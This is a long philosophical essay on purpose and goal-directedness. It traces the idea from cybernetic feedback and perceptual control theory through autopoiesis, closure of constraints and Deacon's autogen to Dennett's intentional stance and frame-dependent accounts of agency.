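Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that Taylor and Scheffler had mainly attacked the black-box method and the word "teleological". Both these critics and the cyberneticians had accepted the concept of feedback more or less on intuition, and Wimsatt thought it deserved more scrutiny.

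An amplifier shows why the black-box method causes trouble here. *The Engineering of Purpose* recounts how Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, worked out in 1927 how to keep undersea telephone amplifiers steady as their vacuum tubes aged. He built amplifiers much stronger than necessary and used negative feedback to cancel most of the amplification.

If an amplifier multiplies a signal by 100 and a loop subtracts 9% of the output from the input, the overall amplification is 100/(1 + 100 × 0.09), which is 10. An amplifier that multiplies by 10 and has no loop would match its output for every input, so nobody could tell from the inputs and outputs alone which of the two has feedback.

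Suppose two amplifiers each have a gain of 10, but one has a gain of 100 before a loop feeds 9% of its output back to reduce its input. If worn tubes halve the gain of both, the ordinary amplifier drops from 10 to 5, while the one with the loop drops only to 50/(1 + 50 × 0.09), or about 9.1. An engineer has to look inside or interfere with the parts to find the loop, but the method in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) excluded internal structure.

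There is also a risk of finding feedback everywhere. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which we easily recognise as goal-directed, with a pendulum returning to rest, which we easily recognise is not. But the pendulum also fits the description of a loop that reduces an error, because when it is displaced, a force pulls it towards its lowest point, which reduces the displacement and in turn the force.

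In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues could deny that a pendulum was purposeful because its behaviour was passive. In the 1950 reply, however, Rosenblueth and Wiener allowed that some passive behaviour is purposeful, such as the movement of a compass needle. If a compass needle is purposeful, it's hard to see why a pendulum isn't. They could still refuse to call the pendulum teleological by insisting that real feedback needs a sensor and a separate supply of energy. But that would classify things by how they work inside and not only by what they do.

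### Controlling what one perceives

William Powers's perceptual control theory puts the goal inside the organism. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) argues that organisms control what they perceive rather than what they do. For example, a driver in a gusty crosswind keeps her view of the lane nearly steady by constantly adjusting the wheel to offset the gusts.

*Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (Yin, 2013) illustrates this with a thermostat. The room's temperature stays nearly constant while the heating bill varies with the weather. Someone who tried to explain the bill by the room's temperature would find almost no relation between them.

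Powers thought psychologists had missed this partly because of a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics*. An arrow labelled "input" enters the loop from the left. It stands for the reference value, but readers took it for a stimulus to the senses. Engineers draw it as coming from outside because a person sets the dial on a machine, but nobody can set an organism's reference values that way. Powers said "purpose" is another name for a natural reference signal.

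Powers's definition of error helps with the problem of the missing goal. In the 1943 paper, the error is the distance between the object and its goal, so the goal has to exist. For Powers, it is the difference between what an organism perceives and its own reference value. The cat at the empty hole can have a reference for catching a mouse, and an error because it hasn't caught one, whether or not there is a mouse. But the reference value then begins to look like the desire that Taylor said a feedback account leaves out.

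Powers tested the theory on people with a simple tracking task. A practised subject held a handle and watched a short bar of light, the cursor, on a screen. The cursor's position was the sum of the handle's position and a disturbance, which a computer generated at random and the subject couldn't see. Powers asked the subject to keep the cursor level with a row of dots for a minute. To keep it level, the subject had to cancel the disturbance with the handle, so if the disturbance pushed the cursor up by 7 units, the handle had to bring it down by 7.

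The cursor typically strayed from its target by about 2% of the full scale. The handle's correlation with the disturbance was normally above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, while its correlation with the cursor was normally below 0.1. A psychologist looking for the stimulus behind the hand movements would therefore have dismissed the cursor, even though it was the subject's only source of information about the disturbance.

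Powers estimated that the subjects' loops had a gain of at least 30. Gain is the total strength of the correction round the loop, and a gain of 30 leaves 1/31 (about 3%) of a steady disturbance uncorrected. If a loop this strong made its whole correction in one step, it would multiply the error by −30 each time. Powers showed that the loop stays stable if it moves only part of the way at each step. With a gain of 30, moving 1/31 of the way removes the error in one step, and moving more than 2/31 makes the error grow. This limit is the same as k = 2 in the earlier example.

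The results fit the theory closely, but the task suited it because the disturbance changed slowly. Its fastest swings took about five seconds, which left time for feedback to work. The frog's strike is over too soon for that. Powers also reported typical results for practised subjects and did not say how many people he had tested.

Powers applied the same equations to rats pressing a lever for food. If a rat keeps its food supply at 2 pellets a minute and each pellet takes 10 presses, it will press 20 times a minute. If each pellet takes 20 presses, it should press 40 times a minute. If each pellet takes 10 presses again and someone drops a free pellet into the dish every minute, the rat should press only 10 times a minute, and with two free pellets a minute it should stop. Its pressing rate varies from 0 to 40 a minute, but its reference value stays at 2 pellets a minute. Powers noted that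 animals do press faster when each pellet takes more presses and slow down when they get free food.

### The test for the controlled variable

Perceptual control theory also offers a way to find out what a system's goal is. An experimenter guesses which variable the system is controlling, works out how much a disturbance would change it if the system did nothing to keep it steady, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable changes much less than expected, the system is probably controlling it. The experimenter then checks that the system has to sense the variable to control it.

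Powers tried this with four cursors, each with its own random disturbance. The handle moved all four at once, two in one direction and two in the other. He asked the subject to choose any cursor and hold it steady. If the handle's effect and the disturbance each have a variance of 100 and are unrelated, a cursor the subject isn't controlling should have a variance of about 200. A cursor with a variance of 2 would reveal which one the subject had chosen. When Powers covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, the subject lost control of it, while covering the other three made no difference.

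Subjects could also control less obvious things, such as the distance between two cursors, which then wandered up and down together. Powers counted 16 such relations that a person could hold constant, though only one at a time, because the handle could move in only one way. The apparatus was the same for all 16, so the person must have chosen which one to control.

The test partly answers Taylor's objection about multiple goals. If a ship tows a noisy decoy and the torpedo follows the decoy, the torpedo was steering by the noise, not the ship. The check on sensing also excludes the pendulum, which has no sensor to cover. But the test can only distinguish goals that an experimenter can vary independently. If the loudest noise always came from a ship, disturbing one would disturb the other, and the test couldn't show which one the torpedo was following. The test would also have to be subtle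 to distinguish the driver who wants to kill from the one who plans to brake.

### What sets the highest reference value?

Powers proposed that higher loops set the reference values of lower ones, including the value a subject uses to hold a cursor steady. A driver who wants to be at work by nine sees that she is running late, and this error raises the speed she tries to keep. The loop that controls her speed then sets how hard her foot should press, and a loop in her leg adjusts the muscles until the pressure she senses matches that setting. No loop has to calculate the muscle contractions in advance.

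Powers's book *The Control of Perception* arranges these loops in numbered orders. Fourth-order systems control transitions, fifth-order systems control sequences, and higher orders sit above them. Yin argues that organisms differ from existing man-made control systems chiefly in having internal reference signals, since a person sets a thermostat but an animal's reference signals are its own. This is true of a simple thermostat, but engineers also build machines in which one loop sets another's reference value, so a lower loop in a chemical plant may get its value from inside the plant. The difference Yin describes therefore depends on where the highest loop's reference value comes from.

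In Powers's experiments, the highest observable value was the subject's decision to follow the instructions. A still higher loop may have produced that decision, but, as with the marathon runner, that only moves the question up a level. His theory ends the regress with inherited reference values for states of the body, such as temperature and chemistry. When one of these states stays wrong for long, a process he called reorganisation changes the other loops more or less at random until the error falls. A hungry baby who tries many things might develop a loop for reaching towards food this way.

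This stops the regress without a little man at the top, but the animal does not choose its inherited values. It has no more choice over its normal temperature than a thermostat has over its setting. Natural selection left animals with these values because those with very different ones tended to die. *William T. Powers*, a page from the International Association for Perceptual Control Theory, includes his claim that a mechanism of this kind can have inner purposes "in the full humanistic sense". Showing this for the woman who decides to run a marathon would require tracing her decision through many levels of learned loops to inherited values, which Powers's experiments with cursors come nowhere near doing.

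An animal dies if its temperature goes too far from its reference value, and its feedback loop stops working too, whereas a thermostat can still work in a freezing house. The philosopher Hans Jonas objected to cybernetics for this reason, arguing that a feedback machine has no stake of its own in reaching its goal.

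## Purposes that belong to self-maintaining systems

Jonas made this objection in 1953, ten years after "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" appeared. He granted that a servomechanism, a machine that steers itself by feedback, can carry out a purpose, but denied that it has one of its own. A torpedo, for example, is no worse off if it misses its ship, and hitting the ship destroys it.

### What an organism stands to lose

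Jonas argued that when a man steers a ship, we say the purpose is his, even if he relies on instruments, and we don't think he and the ship have merged into one purposive thing. According to Nahas, the cyberneticians had trouble accepting this because they treated human and automatic steering alike, as in their example of the car following a man. They would therefore have to credit the purpose to the whole arrangement of pilot, rudder and connections.

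The feedback loop between the pilot's eyes and hands doesn't explain the purpose of holding a course, which is a means to something else, such as delivering grain. If the pilot is only following orders, feedback describes his part well, but the purpose belongs to whoever gave the orders, and we have to ask where that person got it. Powers ended a similar regress with inherited reference values. Jonas ended it with what he called ultimate concerns, which he traced to the way all living things persist. Unlike a stone, which lasts without doing anything, an organism lasts only while it takes in matter and energy to rebuild itself. Jonas wrote in 1968, "'To be' is the organism's intrinsic goal."

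He also used purpose tremor to argue against the cyberneticians who had cited it as an example. A patient who spills his water has failed, because he wanted to drink it, whereas a machine that swings more and more widely around a light has failed only if somebody wanted it to do otherwise.

Jonas thought that we can recognise purpose in other organisms only because we know it from our own case. In his view, an observer without a body would see the chemistry of metabolism but not its purpose. Most later theorists did not adopt this view. Carl Sachs examines Jonas's dispute with cybernetics in *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), and Nahas credits Sachs with observing that one can accept Jonas's criticism and still stay within natural science.

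Newer theories of self-maintaining systems kept the cybernetic idea of constraint but changed where the constraints come from. A workshop made the parts that constrain the steam in a mill engine. In these theories, the constraints that explain a system's goals must also help produce that system.

### Autopoiesis

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-making, in 1972. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which in turn continually regenerate the network and make it a distinct unit in space. Their main example was the cell. A cell's enzymes help build the fatty molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to go on reacting. Maturana and Varela called a machine that produces something other than itself, such as a car factory, "allopoietic".

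Nahas connects the idea to Ashby's work on systems that hold certain variables steady. A thermostat holds a temperature steady, while an autopoietic system holds its own unity steady, so it has something to lose if it fails. Maturana and Varela, however, called living systems purposeless and regarded purpose as something an observer adds to the description. Varela later changed his mind in a paper with Andreas Weber, which drew on Kant and Jonas and came out in 2002, shortly after Varela's death.

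García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, objects that some non-living processes meet the definition of autopoiesis. His example is autocatalysis, in which the product of a chemical reaction speeds up the reaction that makes it. A defender of the definition could reply that an autopoietic system must make its own boundary, which a reaction in an open beaker doesn't do.

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, raise a more basic objection. Maturana and Varela described a cell's organisation as closed, but did not specify which things form the closed circle or how it relates to the matter and energy that constantly flow through the cell. Without those details, it's hard to say how a cell differs from the many other circular processes in nature, such as the water cycle.

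### The cycle of work and constraint

The American theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman supplied part of what was missing by considering how organisms get work out of energy. He started from the chemist Peter Atkins's description of work as a constrained release of energy. Steam from a kettle spreads in all directions and barely moves anything around it. Steam in the mill engine's cylinder can expand only by pushing the piston, so it does work. The cylinder is the constraint, and somebody in a foundry had to do work to make it before the engine could run.

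A cell makes its own parts. When it breaks down sugar, its enzymes and membranes channel some of the released energy into building molecules, including new enzymes and new pieces of membrane. This is Kauffman's work-constraint cycle, in which constraints (here, the enzymes and membranes) turn a release of energy into work, and the work rebuilds the constraints. The cycle needs a continuing supply of sugar from outside the cell.

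### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio wanted to state exactly what closes in such a cycle. They distinguish processes, in which matter and energy change, from constraints, which affect those changes without being used up by them. Suppose A becomes B. Something else, C, is a constraint on this process, at a particular time scale, if it meets two conditions:

- The change from A to B happens differently under C's influence than it would without it.
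- The features of C that make the difference stay the same through the process, at that time scale.

Blood vessels meet both conditions for being a constraint on oxygen transport. They carry oxygen close to every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse through the body. They also have the same shape before and after the oxygen passes from the lungs to the tissues. Vessels do change over longer periods, as when new ones grow, so whether they count as a constraint depends on the time scale. An enzyme changes while it is bound to the molecules it works on but returns to its original form when it releases them, so it counts as a constraint over the whole reaction but not over a part of it.

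The heart looks like an exception because it seems to give energy to the blood, but Montévil and Mossio distinguish the constraint from the process it acts on. The chemical energy in the heart's muscle cells belongs to the process, and each beat uses some of it up. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which includes the fibres in the cells, the shape of the chambers and the tissue that conducts electrical signals. This architecture directs the energy into driving blood round the body rather than producing scattered twitches, and it is approximately the same after a beat as before it.

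Constraints wear out over days and years. One constraint depends on another when the second is needed to channel the process that makes or repairs the first. The heart depends on the coronary arteries, which carry the oxygen and nutrients that heart muscle needs to replace its worn proteins. The arteries also depend on the heart, because the cells in their walls need the blood it pumps.

A set of constraints is closed if every member depends directly on another member and also helps to maintain another member. Montévil and Mossio add that the set must not split into two separate closed sets, so two unrelated cats don't count as one system. Smaller sets within an animal, such as the heart and arteries, might also seem to qualify, so Montévil and Mossio ascribe closure only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the available description. That set is roughly the whole animal,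 because the heart and arteries also depend on the lungs, the gut and thousands of enzymes, all of which depend on them in turn.

A cardiac pacemaker helps to maintain the closed set but doesn't belong to it. It constrains the heart's rhythm, and the patient may die without it, but the patient's body doesn't repair its wires or replace its battery. The mill engine's governor also meets both conditions for a constraint, since it changes the flow of steam and each stroke leaves it unchanged, but no part of the engine maintains it.

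The water cycle fails the test for another reason. Clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another, so they are stages of a process and not constraints on each other. The sun and the ground shape the cycle from outside. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, use closure to explain why organisms have purposes of their own. An organism's activity helps produce the conditions it needs to continue, and they think this justifies saying that the activity is for the sake of the organism's existence.

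Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, use closure to separate the function of an organ from its side effects. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but its function is pumping, because only pumping helps to maintain the body that maintains the heart. On the more familiar evolutionary account, pumping is the function because it helped the ancestors of today's animals to survive and reproduce. On the closure account, a heart's function depends on what hearts do in living bodies now, where each heart's earlier pumping has helped keep its own muscle alive.

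### Causes that do not push

In *Dynamics in Action* (1999), the philosopher Alicia Juarrero argued that a constraint causes things by changing how likely they are, even if it passes no energy or matter to the process it affects. If this seems odd, she argued, it is only because modern philosophers came to think of every cause as a push. Her account is close to Bateson's negative explanation, but she was more interested in what constraints make possible than in what they exclude.

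She distinguished constraints that make some outcomes more likely than others from constraints that make one thing depend on another. English spelling has both kinds. E is more common than Z, but the chance of a U depends heavily on whether the previous letter was a Q. If all 26 letters were equally likely at every position, specifying the next one would take 4.7 bits, whereas after a Q it takes almost none. Restricting which letters can follow others also makes words possible, because letters that varied independently would produce only gibberish.

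Montévil and Mossio think a constraint can look limiting or creative depending on the time scale. Suppose a reaction would take 100 years on its own, and an enzyme speeds it up a billionfold, to about three seconds. Over many centuries, the enzyme only favours a reaction that would have happened anyway, but within the life of a cell, it brings about one that would otherwise almost never happen.

Juarrero also used constraints to explain human action. A wink and a blink can look the same, but a wink is deliberate. On her account, the intention to wink continues to make some movements more likely than others until the act is complete, rather than only setting off the movement. This fits the woman training for a marathon, whose decision in January makes her more likely to get up on any given morning in June but doesn't push her out of bed. However, Juarrero argues largely from the general behaviour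 of complex systems, and finding out what in a brain does the constraining is a separate task.

### Deacon's autogen

Organisms are so complicated that it's hard to see which features give them purposes. The American anthropologist Terrence Deacon therefore tried to work out the simplest system that could act for its own sake, which he called an autogen. It combines two kinds of process that chemists know well, but the autogen is a thought experiment.

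Ordinary self-organising processes have a defect from this point of view, because they use up what they depend on. A crystal grows in a supersaturated solution until it exhausts the solution. A whirlpool over a plughole drains the bath that keeps it going. In García-Valdecasas's account, such processes tend to produce entropy, a measure of disorder, as fast as possible, and so undermine the conditions they need to exist.

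The autogen links two of these processes so that each stops the other from running to its end:

1. Two catalysts float in water that contains raw materials. Each catalyst speeds up the production of the other, so both multiply. Left alone, they would drift apart or run out of raw materials, and the reaction would stop.
2. The reactions also give off a by-product whose molecules stick together into closed shells, as the proteins in the coat of a virus do. Normally the shells would stop forming once they had used up the loose molecules nearby.
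3. Because the catalysts keep producing more of these molecules, shells tend to form where the catalysts are most concentrated, and some shells close around a sample of both.
4. Inside a closed shell, the raw materials soon run out and the reactions stop. The catalysts can no longer drift apart, however, so the system keeps its ability to start again.
5. If heat or a knock breaks the shell, the catalysts spill out. When there are raw materials nearby, the catalysts make more of themselves and more shell molecules, and a new shell closes around them. If two shells form, the autogen has reproduced.

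Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, describe self-maintaining systems as processes that produce the supporting and limiting conditions for each other. In an autogen, the catalysts keep up the local supply of shell molecules, and the shell keeps the catalysts from dispersing. After damage, the autogen restores its own ability to restore itself. García-Valdecasas regards this as a sharp transition from systems without any norms to systems that have beneficial ends of their own.

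The transition seems less sharp if we follow a single autogen through its cycle. For most of its existence it does nothing. When it breaks, each molecule reacts as it would in any other solution. An autogen also can't look for raw materials, so one that breaks in water without them can't re-form. Deacon can reply that a dormant seed does very little too, and that we shouldn't expect the simplest case to closely resemble an animal.

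García-Valdecasas presents this approach as an alternative to closure, but the two may be closer than he suggests. The shell constrains the movement of the catalysts, the catalysts constrain the reactions, and each helps maintain the other. Montévil and Mossio deliberately leave open whether some complex chemical systems could count as closed. The two approaches differ most clearly in the kind of evidence that would help. A chemist could try to build an autogen and see whether it recovers, but nobody has a complete list of the constraints in even one cell.

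### Can a constraint represent an end?

In a talk called *Teleodynamics*, García-Valdecasas argues that acting for an end requires a representation of that end. Someone who sets out to find lunch has a general type of result in mind but hasn't settled how to get it. Since the lunch is in the future, something in the present has to represent it. Following Deacon, García-Valdecasas identifies this representation with constraints in a physical medium that exists now and can channel work towards that end.

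The joints in the carpenter's chair constrain its legs but represent nothing, so being a constraint isn't enough for representation. Deacon's proposal is easier to follow in an extended version of the autogen, where the shell also encloses a long molecule and the catalysts stick to it in an order that depends on its sequence of units. When the shell breaks, this order affects which catalysts meet first and so which reactions start. The sequence now carries some of the constraints needed to rebuild the autogen, somewhat as DNA carries constraints on building a cell. If a unit changes, the rebuilding may go wrong, so it begins to make sense to call the sequence mistaken.

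In the extended autogen, the molecule's sequence exists before the rebuilding starts, so the future doesn't have to act on the present. But the molecule could represent only the organisation it belongs to. The extended autogen doesn't show how a constraint could come to represent something outside the system that may not exist, such as the El Dorado that Raleigh searched for.

### Norms and conditions of persistence

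A heart that stops pumping seems to have failed at something, but a stone that stops rolling does not. Mossio and Bich hold that closure explains the difference. The whole system's existence depends on what its constraints do, and this dependence sets the standard that the constraints can fail to meet.

A candle flame makes the claim look doubtful. Its heat melts the wax, which climbs the wick and feeds the flame. If the flame gets too cool it goes out, but nobody thinks a weak flame is doing its job badly. Mossio and Bich can point out that the flame doesn't make its own wick, and they treat simple self-organising systems like this as controversial cases. Even so, excluding the flame doesn't show that organisms have norms. An animal will die if its heart stops, but this only describes what keeps the animal alive. To conclude that the heart ought to beat, we have to add that the animal's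 survival is an end, which is the point in dispute.

The best reply is to adopt a weaker notion of an intrinsic norm. A knife ought to be sharp, given that its owner wants to cut bread. A heart ought to pump, given that the animal persists through its own activity, and here nobody else supplies the end. If a norm needs only that to be intrinsic, closure does provide one. But closure doesn't show that survival matters to the animal, as Jonas thought it did.

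Illness raises a different problem for closure. Montévil and Mossio treat closure as a yes-or-no matter, so a cat with a fever has it as fully as a healthy cat. Death could then count as a failure, but sickness could not. The French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem, whom Nahas discusses alongside Jonas, understood health as the capacity to adapt to a changing environment and adopt new norms when old ones fail. On this view, someone who is ill can still live, but only in a narrower range of conditions. Supporters of closure can account for this by adding constraints that regulate the others, such as those that change an animal's temperature during an infection. Health then comes in degrees, because one animal can withstand more kinds of disturbance than another.

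López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, agree that persistence is too weak a test, because flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. They call a system autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints, and goal-directed, in a narrower sense than usual, if its activity favours its own survival. Agency requires the system to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures. They add a still stronger condition, open-endedness, for systems that can rebuild the standards by which they will survive.

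The argument for anticipation starts from the fact that constraints act, decay and regenerate at different speeds. A squirrel's fat reserves, for example, take weeks to build up, and in winter it may be too late to start. A squirrel that collected nuts only when it was starving would correct its error as a feedback loop should, but too late to survive. Squirrels that store nuts in autumn are responding to a shortage that hasn't happened yet.

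The anti-aircraft predictor also made predictions, but it regenerated none of its own parts, and its survival didn't depend on the aircraft's future position. For López-Díaz and Gershenson, anticipation has to come from the system's own organisation. It needn't be conscious. For example, a young squirrel stores nuts even though it has never seen a winter. But this example also shows that the condition is hard to apply. If shortening days trigger the hoarding, one could argue that the anticipation came from natural selection and the squirrel merely reacts to the light. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose experimental signs of anticipation that might separate such cases, but they call these signs provisional. They also intend their framework to cover artificial systems, although Mossio and Bich consider closure outside biology highly unlikely.

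### Acts that do not serve survival

On the closure view, a system's purposes are whatever activities explain its continued existence. Nahas points out that such a system can have only one kind of goal, which is to continue existing. This may be the view's most damaging consequence, because animals play and people do crosswords with no obvious benefit to their survival. One can usually suggest some benefit, such as practice for hunting or relief from stress. But if every activity must have a hidden benefit, the theory fits anything an animal might do.

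Pacific salmon stop eating, swim up a river, spawn and die. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno accounted for such cases in 2011 by extending the self-maintaining organisation across generations, so that reproduction helps to maintain something that outlasts the individual. A worker honeybee is harder to account for because she usually leaves no offspring. When she stings a mammal, her barbed sting tears out of her body and she dies. It could be said that the colony maintains itself through her, and Mossio and Bich allow that some systems larger than a single organism might be closed. However, Montévil and Mossio describe a group of people in which some hunt and others cook, and suggest that its members depend on each other too indirectly for the group to be closed in the strict sense. The same might be true of a colony. If a colony is closed, the purpose of the sting belongs to the colony, even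 though an individual bee does the stinging.

A political prisoner's hunger strike is highly purposive, but it fits none of these descriptions. She knows she may die, she may have no children, and her death may not help her movement.

Barandiaran and Rama offer a way to tie goals less closely to bodily survival. They treat goals as temporary patterns that constrain what an animal perceives and does, and that form part of how its whole sensorimotor organisation maintains itself. What maintains itself can include skills and habits. Smoking is a plausible example, since each cigarette strengthens the habit that leads to the next one while damaging the smoker's lungs. The hunger striker also keeps up a way of acting despite strong pressure to stop. But she is prepared to die, which would end her habits along with everything else.

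A better response is to separate what a system needs in order to have goals at all from what determines which goals it has. Nahas draws a similar distinction. A supporter of closure could then claim only that nothing has goals of its own unless it maintains itself. This is compatible with the hunger strike, since the prisoner has to stay alive for weeks to carry it out, and the strike puts pressure on her jailers because she could die. But closure then no longer explains why she is refusing food rather than, say, writing a letter.

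### The ecological account

Nahas prefers to build on an account of agency by the philosophers Denis Walsh and Fermín Fulda, which does not start from self-maintenance. On their account, a goal is a state that an organism can reliably reach in a range of circumstances, and a repertoire is the set of things the organism can do. An affordance is what a situation offers the organism, given its goal and repertoire. For example, a hollow tree affords shelter to an owl but not to a trout. An agent is a system that selects from its repertoire according to what its situation affords for reaching its goals.

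On this view, we can study agency without knowing how an organism's parts produce it. Fulda compares agency to the viscosity of a liquid. Honey's thickness comes from its molecules, but physicists can measure it and relate it to other large-scale properties without tracking the molecules. In the same way, we can see that a rabbit is fleeing without knowing the chemistry of its cells.

Walsh also gives a different account of what a purpose explains. A mechanism explains its effect by showing what produces it, whereas a goal explains the means to it by showing why the organism needs them. William James illustrated the difference with iron filings and lovers. If we put a card between a magnet and some filings, the filings press against the card indefinitely. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he finds a way round it or over it. He changes his path to suit the obstacle because he needs one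 that leads to Juliet, and he would take a different path if he loved somebody else. A goal can be anything that changes behaviour in this systematic way, so the hunger striker's goal can be the release of her comrades.

This account handles a variety of goals much better than closure does, but it takes for granted what the closure theorists tried to explain. Nahas acknowledges that it may leave unclear which systems it applies to. A torpedo, for example, can reach a ship from many starting points, and it turns its rudder according to where the ship is. It seems to have a goal and a small repertoire, so excluding it requires a further condition.

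For Nahas, an agent must pursue a way of life, meaning that its many goal-directed activities fit together over its whole life cycle. A salmon feeds at sea, finds its river, changes its body for fresh water and spawns, and each activity makes sense in relation to the others. Even dying in the river can belong to that way of life. The torpedo fails the condition because it has only one activity. People are harder to judge because they can break with the way they have lived. Citing the same facts about what the prisoner did, her friends may see the strike as a natural continuation of her life, while her parents see it as throwing that life away.

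## Goals as part of an observer's description

On the observer view, giving a system a goal is a way of describing its movements, not reporting a further fact about it. The hunger striker's friends and parents, for example, describe the same acts in different ways. Such descriptions can fit well or badly, and anyone who holds this view has to explain what makes one fit better than another. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow leaned towards the view in 1943, when they used the words "may be interpreted" in their definition of purposeful behavior.

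### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The first is the physical stance, in which we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. The second is the design stance, in which we assume that it will work as it was designed to. Almost anyone can look at an alarm clock and tell when it will ring, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we have to return to the physical stance.

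To take the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it could have noticed, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict that it will leave her knight alone if taking it would lose it a rook, without knowing anything about its circuits. Searle thought such a machine's wants depend on the people who programmed it. For Dennett, if this strategy reliably predicts a great deal of a thing's behaviour, that thing is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

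The intentional stance works well for goals that don't exist. Dennett's basic rule is to attribute true beliefs about whatever matters to the system, and to explain each false belief by a history that consists mostly of true ones. Raleigh believed, correctly, that people had described a golden city to him, and he thought he had reason to trust them, so his search for El Dorado can be explained without any signal from the city.

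However, the strategy also works on things few people would call believers. Dennett applied it to clams, and to apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. If successful prediction is enough to show that something has desires, then lightning has them. Dennett can reply that the electrician's rule gives only a few predictions about lightning, while the same strategy gives thousands about a person in an ordinary day. The difference is then one of degree, which he readily accepted.

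### Patterns that nobody has to notice

Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of every stockbroker by physics alone. He asks whether we would then be believers only in the eyes of observers as limited as ourselves. He answers that the Martians would still miss a real regularity if they didn't see that quite different movements could have the same effect on the market. A broker who wants to buy 500 shares, for example, could telephone the order or send it in writing.

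Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used grids of dots to explain what makes a regularity real. Each grid has ten rows of 90 dots, printed ten black, ten white and so on, which makes five black squares. Random errors change some of the dots. Sending a grid dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, describing the squares and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so the list takes about 90. Dennett's noisiest grid has so many exceptions that describing the squares saves no bits.

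On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if no one finds that description. If we rewrite a grid as a string of letters and digits, we can no longer see the squares, but a creature with different senses might still pick them out.

Observers choose how much detail to ignore. Someone counting the squares in a printed pattern can leave out the exceptions, while someone repairing the printer needs them. Dennett also accepted that two people might explain a person's behaviour equally well using different sets of beliefs, with no deeper fact to settle which of them was right.

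Dennett called his position mild realism. It falls between Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are formulas written in the brain and Richard Rorty's view that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points but help us predict when a chair will tip over. He contrasted centres of gravity with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless.

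An observer could still read a pattern into a system that doesn't have it. For example, an interpreter could match each tremor of a rock to a move in a chess game and claim that the rock was playing chess. But the table of matches would have to contain the whole game, so the pattern would come from the table rather than the rock. Millhouse (2021) proposes a criterion to exclude such cases, which is that if a physical system really has a pattern, a short program should be enough to interpret the system as having it.

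### Putting the observer into the system

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist who edited the proceedings of the Macy conferences, thought cybernetics had to include the people doing the describing. In the 1970s he distinguished the cybernetics of observed systems from the cybernetics of observing systems, which became known as second-order cybernetics. An engineer studying the mill engine in the first way describes a loop of balls, valve and steam. In the second way, she also describes a larger loop that includes her, since she chose to watch the engine's speed, decides what counts as a disturbance, and adjusts the engine when she dislikes what she sees.

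Ashby had already argued that a semaphore's variety depends on who is looking at it. Maturana wrote that everything said is said by an observer, and von Foerster added that it is also said to an observer. Von Foerster also borrowed a distinction from the British cybernetician Gordon Pask, between an observer who states the system's purpose and one who states her own. When a mill owner says that the governor is there to keep the speed steady, he seems to be describing the governor, but he is also saying what he wants from it.

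This creates a regress like the one about the homunculus. If the engine has a goal only because an observer with purposes describes it that way, we can ask who has to observe the observer before she has any purposes. Von Foerster's answer was to accept the circle. Observers describe one another and themselves, and some descriptions settle down as they do so. He was interested in operations that reach a stable value when we repeat them. For example, if we keep halving a number and adding 1, we approach 2 from any starting point:

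- From 10, we get 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on.
- From −6, we get −2, 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on.

If we repeatedly halve a number and add 3, we approach 6 whatever number we start with. Observers who begin with different guesses might agree in the end for a similar reason. But a different rule can lead to a different number, so two groups of observers with different methods could each settle on a stable description and still disagree. Dennett has an easier way out of the regress of observers, because his patterns exist before anybody describes them, including the patterns in the observer's own behaviour.

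### Four properties and a rock

In the machine learning paper *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency as a whole is relative to a choice of description. They consider four properties that an agent is supposed to have, taken largely from earlier work by Barandiaran and others. They argue that we can't decide whether a system has any of these properties without first making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They call a full set of such choices a reference frame.

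Individuality means having a boundary that separates the agent from its surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. We might count the stick as part of what is doing the sensing if she is using it to feel her way through a dark room, but not if she is examining it.

The second property, source of action, means that the system's behaviour originates in the system itself. A bird flapping its wings has this property, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball doesn't. Judging whether a system has it requires a list of possible causes. An analyst who left out the wrecking ball might conclude that the collapse started in the wall.

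Abel and colleagues use "normativity" to mean having goals or norms. They point out that we can find a goal to fit anything that produces outputs. A rock could have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, has a formal version of this problem. Researchers sometimes try to work out from a system's behaviour which rewards it is pursuing. A reward of zero for everything always fits the behaviour, because then no action is better than any other.

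Adaptivity concerns whether inputs influence what the system does. A thermostat turns the boiler on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, so it adapts if any change in output counts. But its rule stays the same, so it does not adapt if adapting requires a change of rule.

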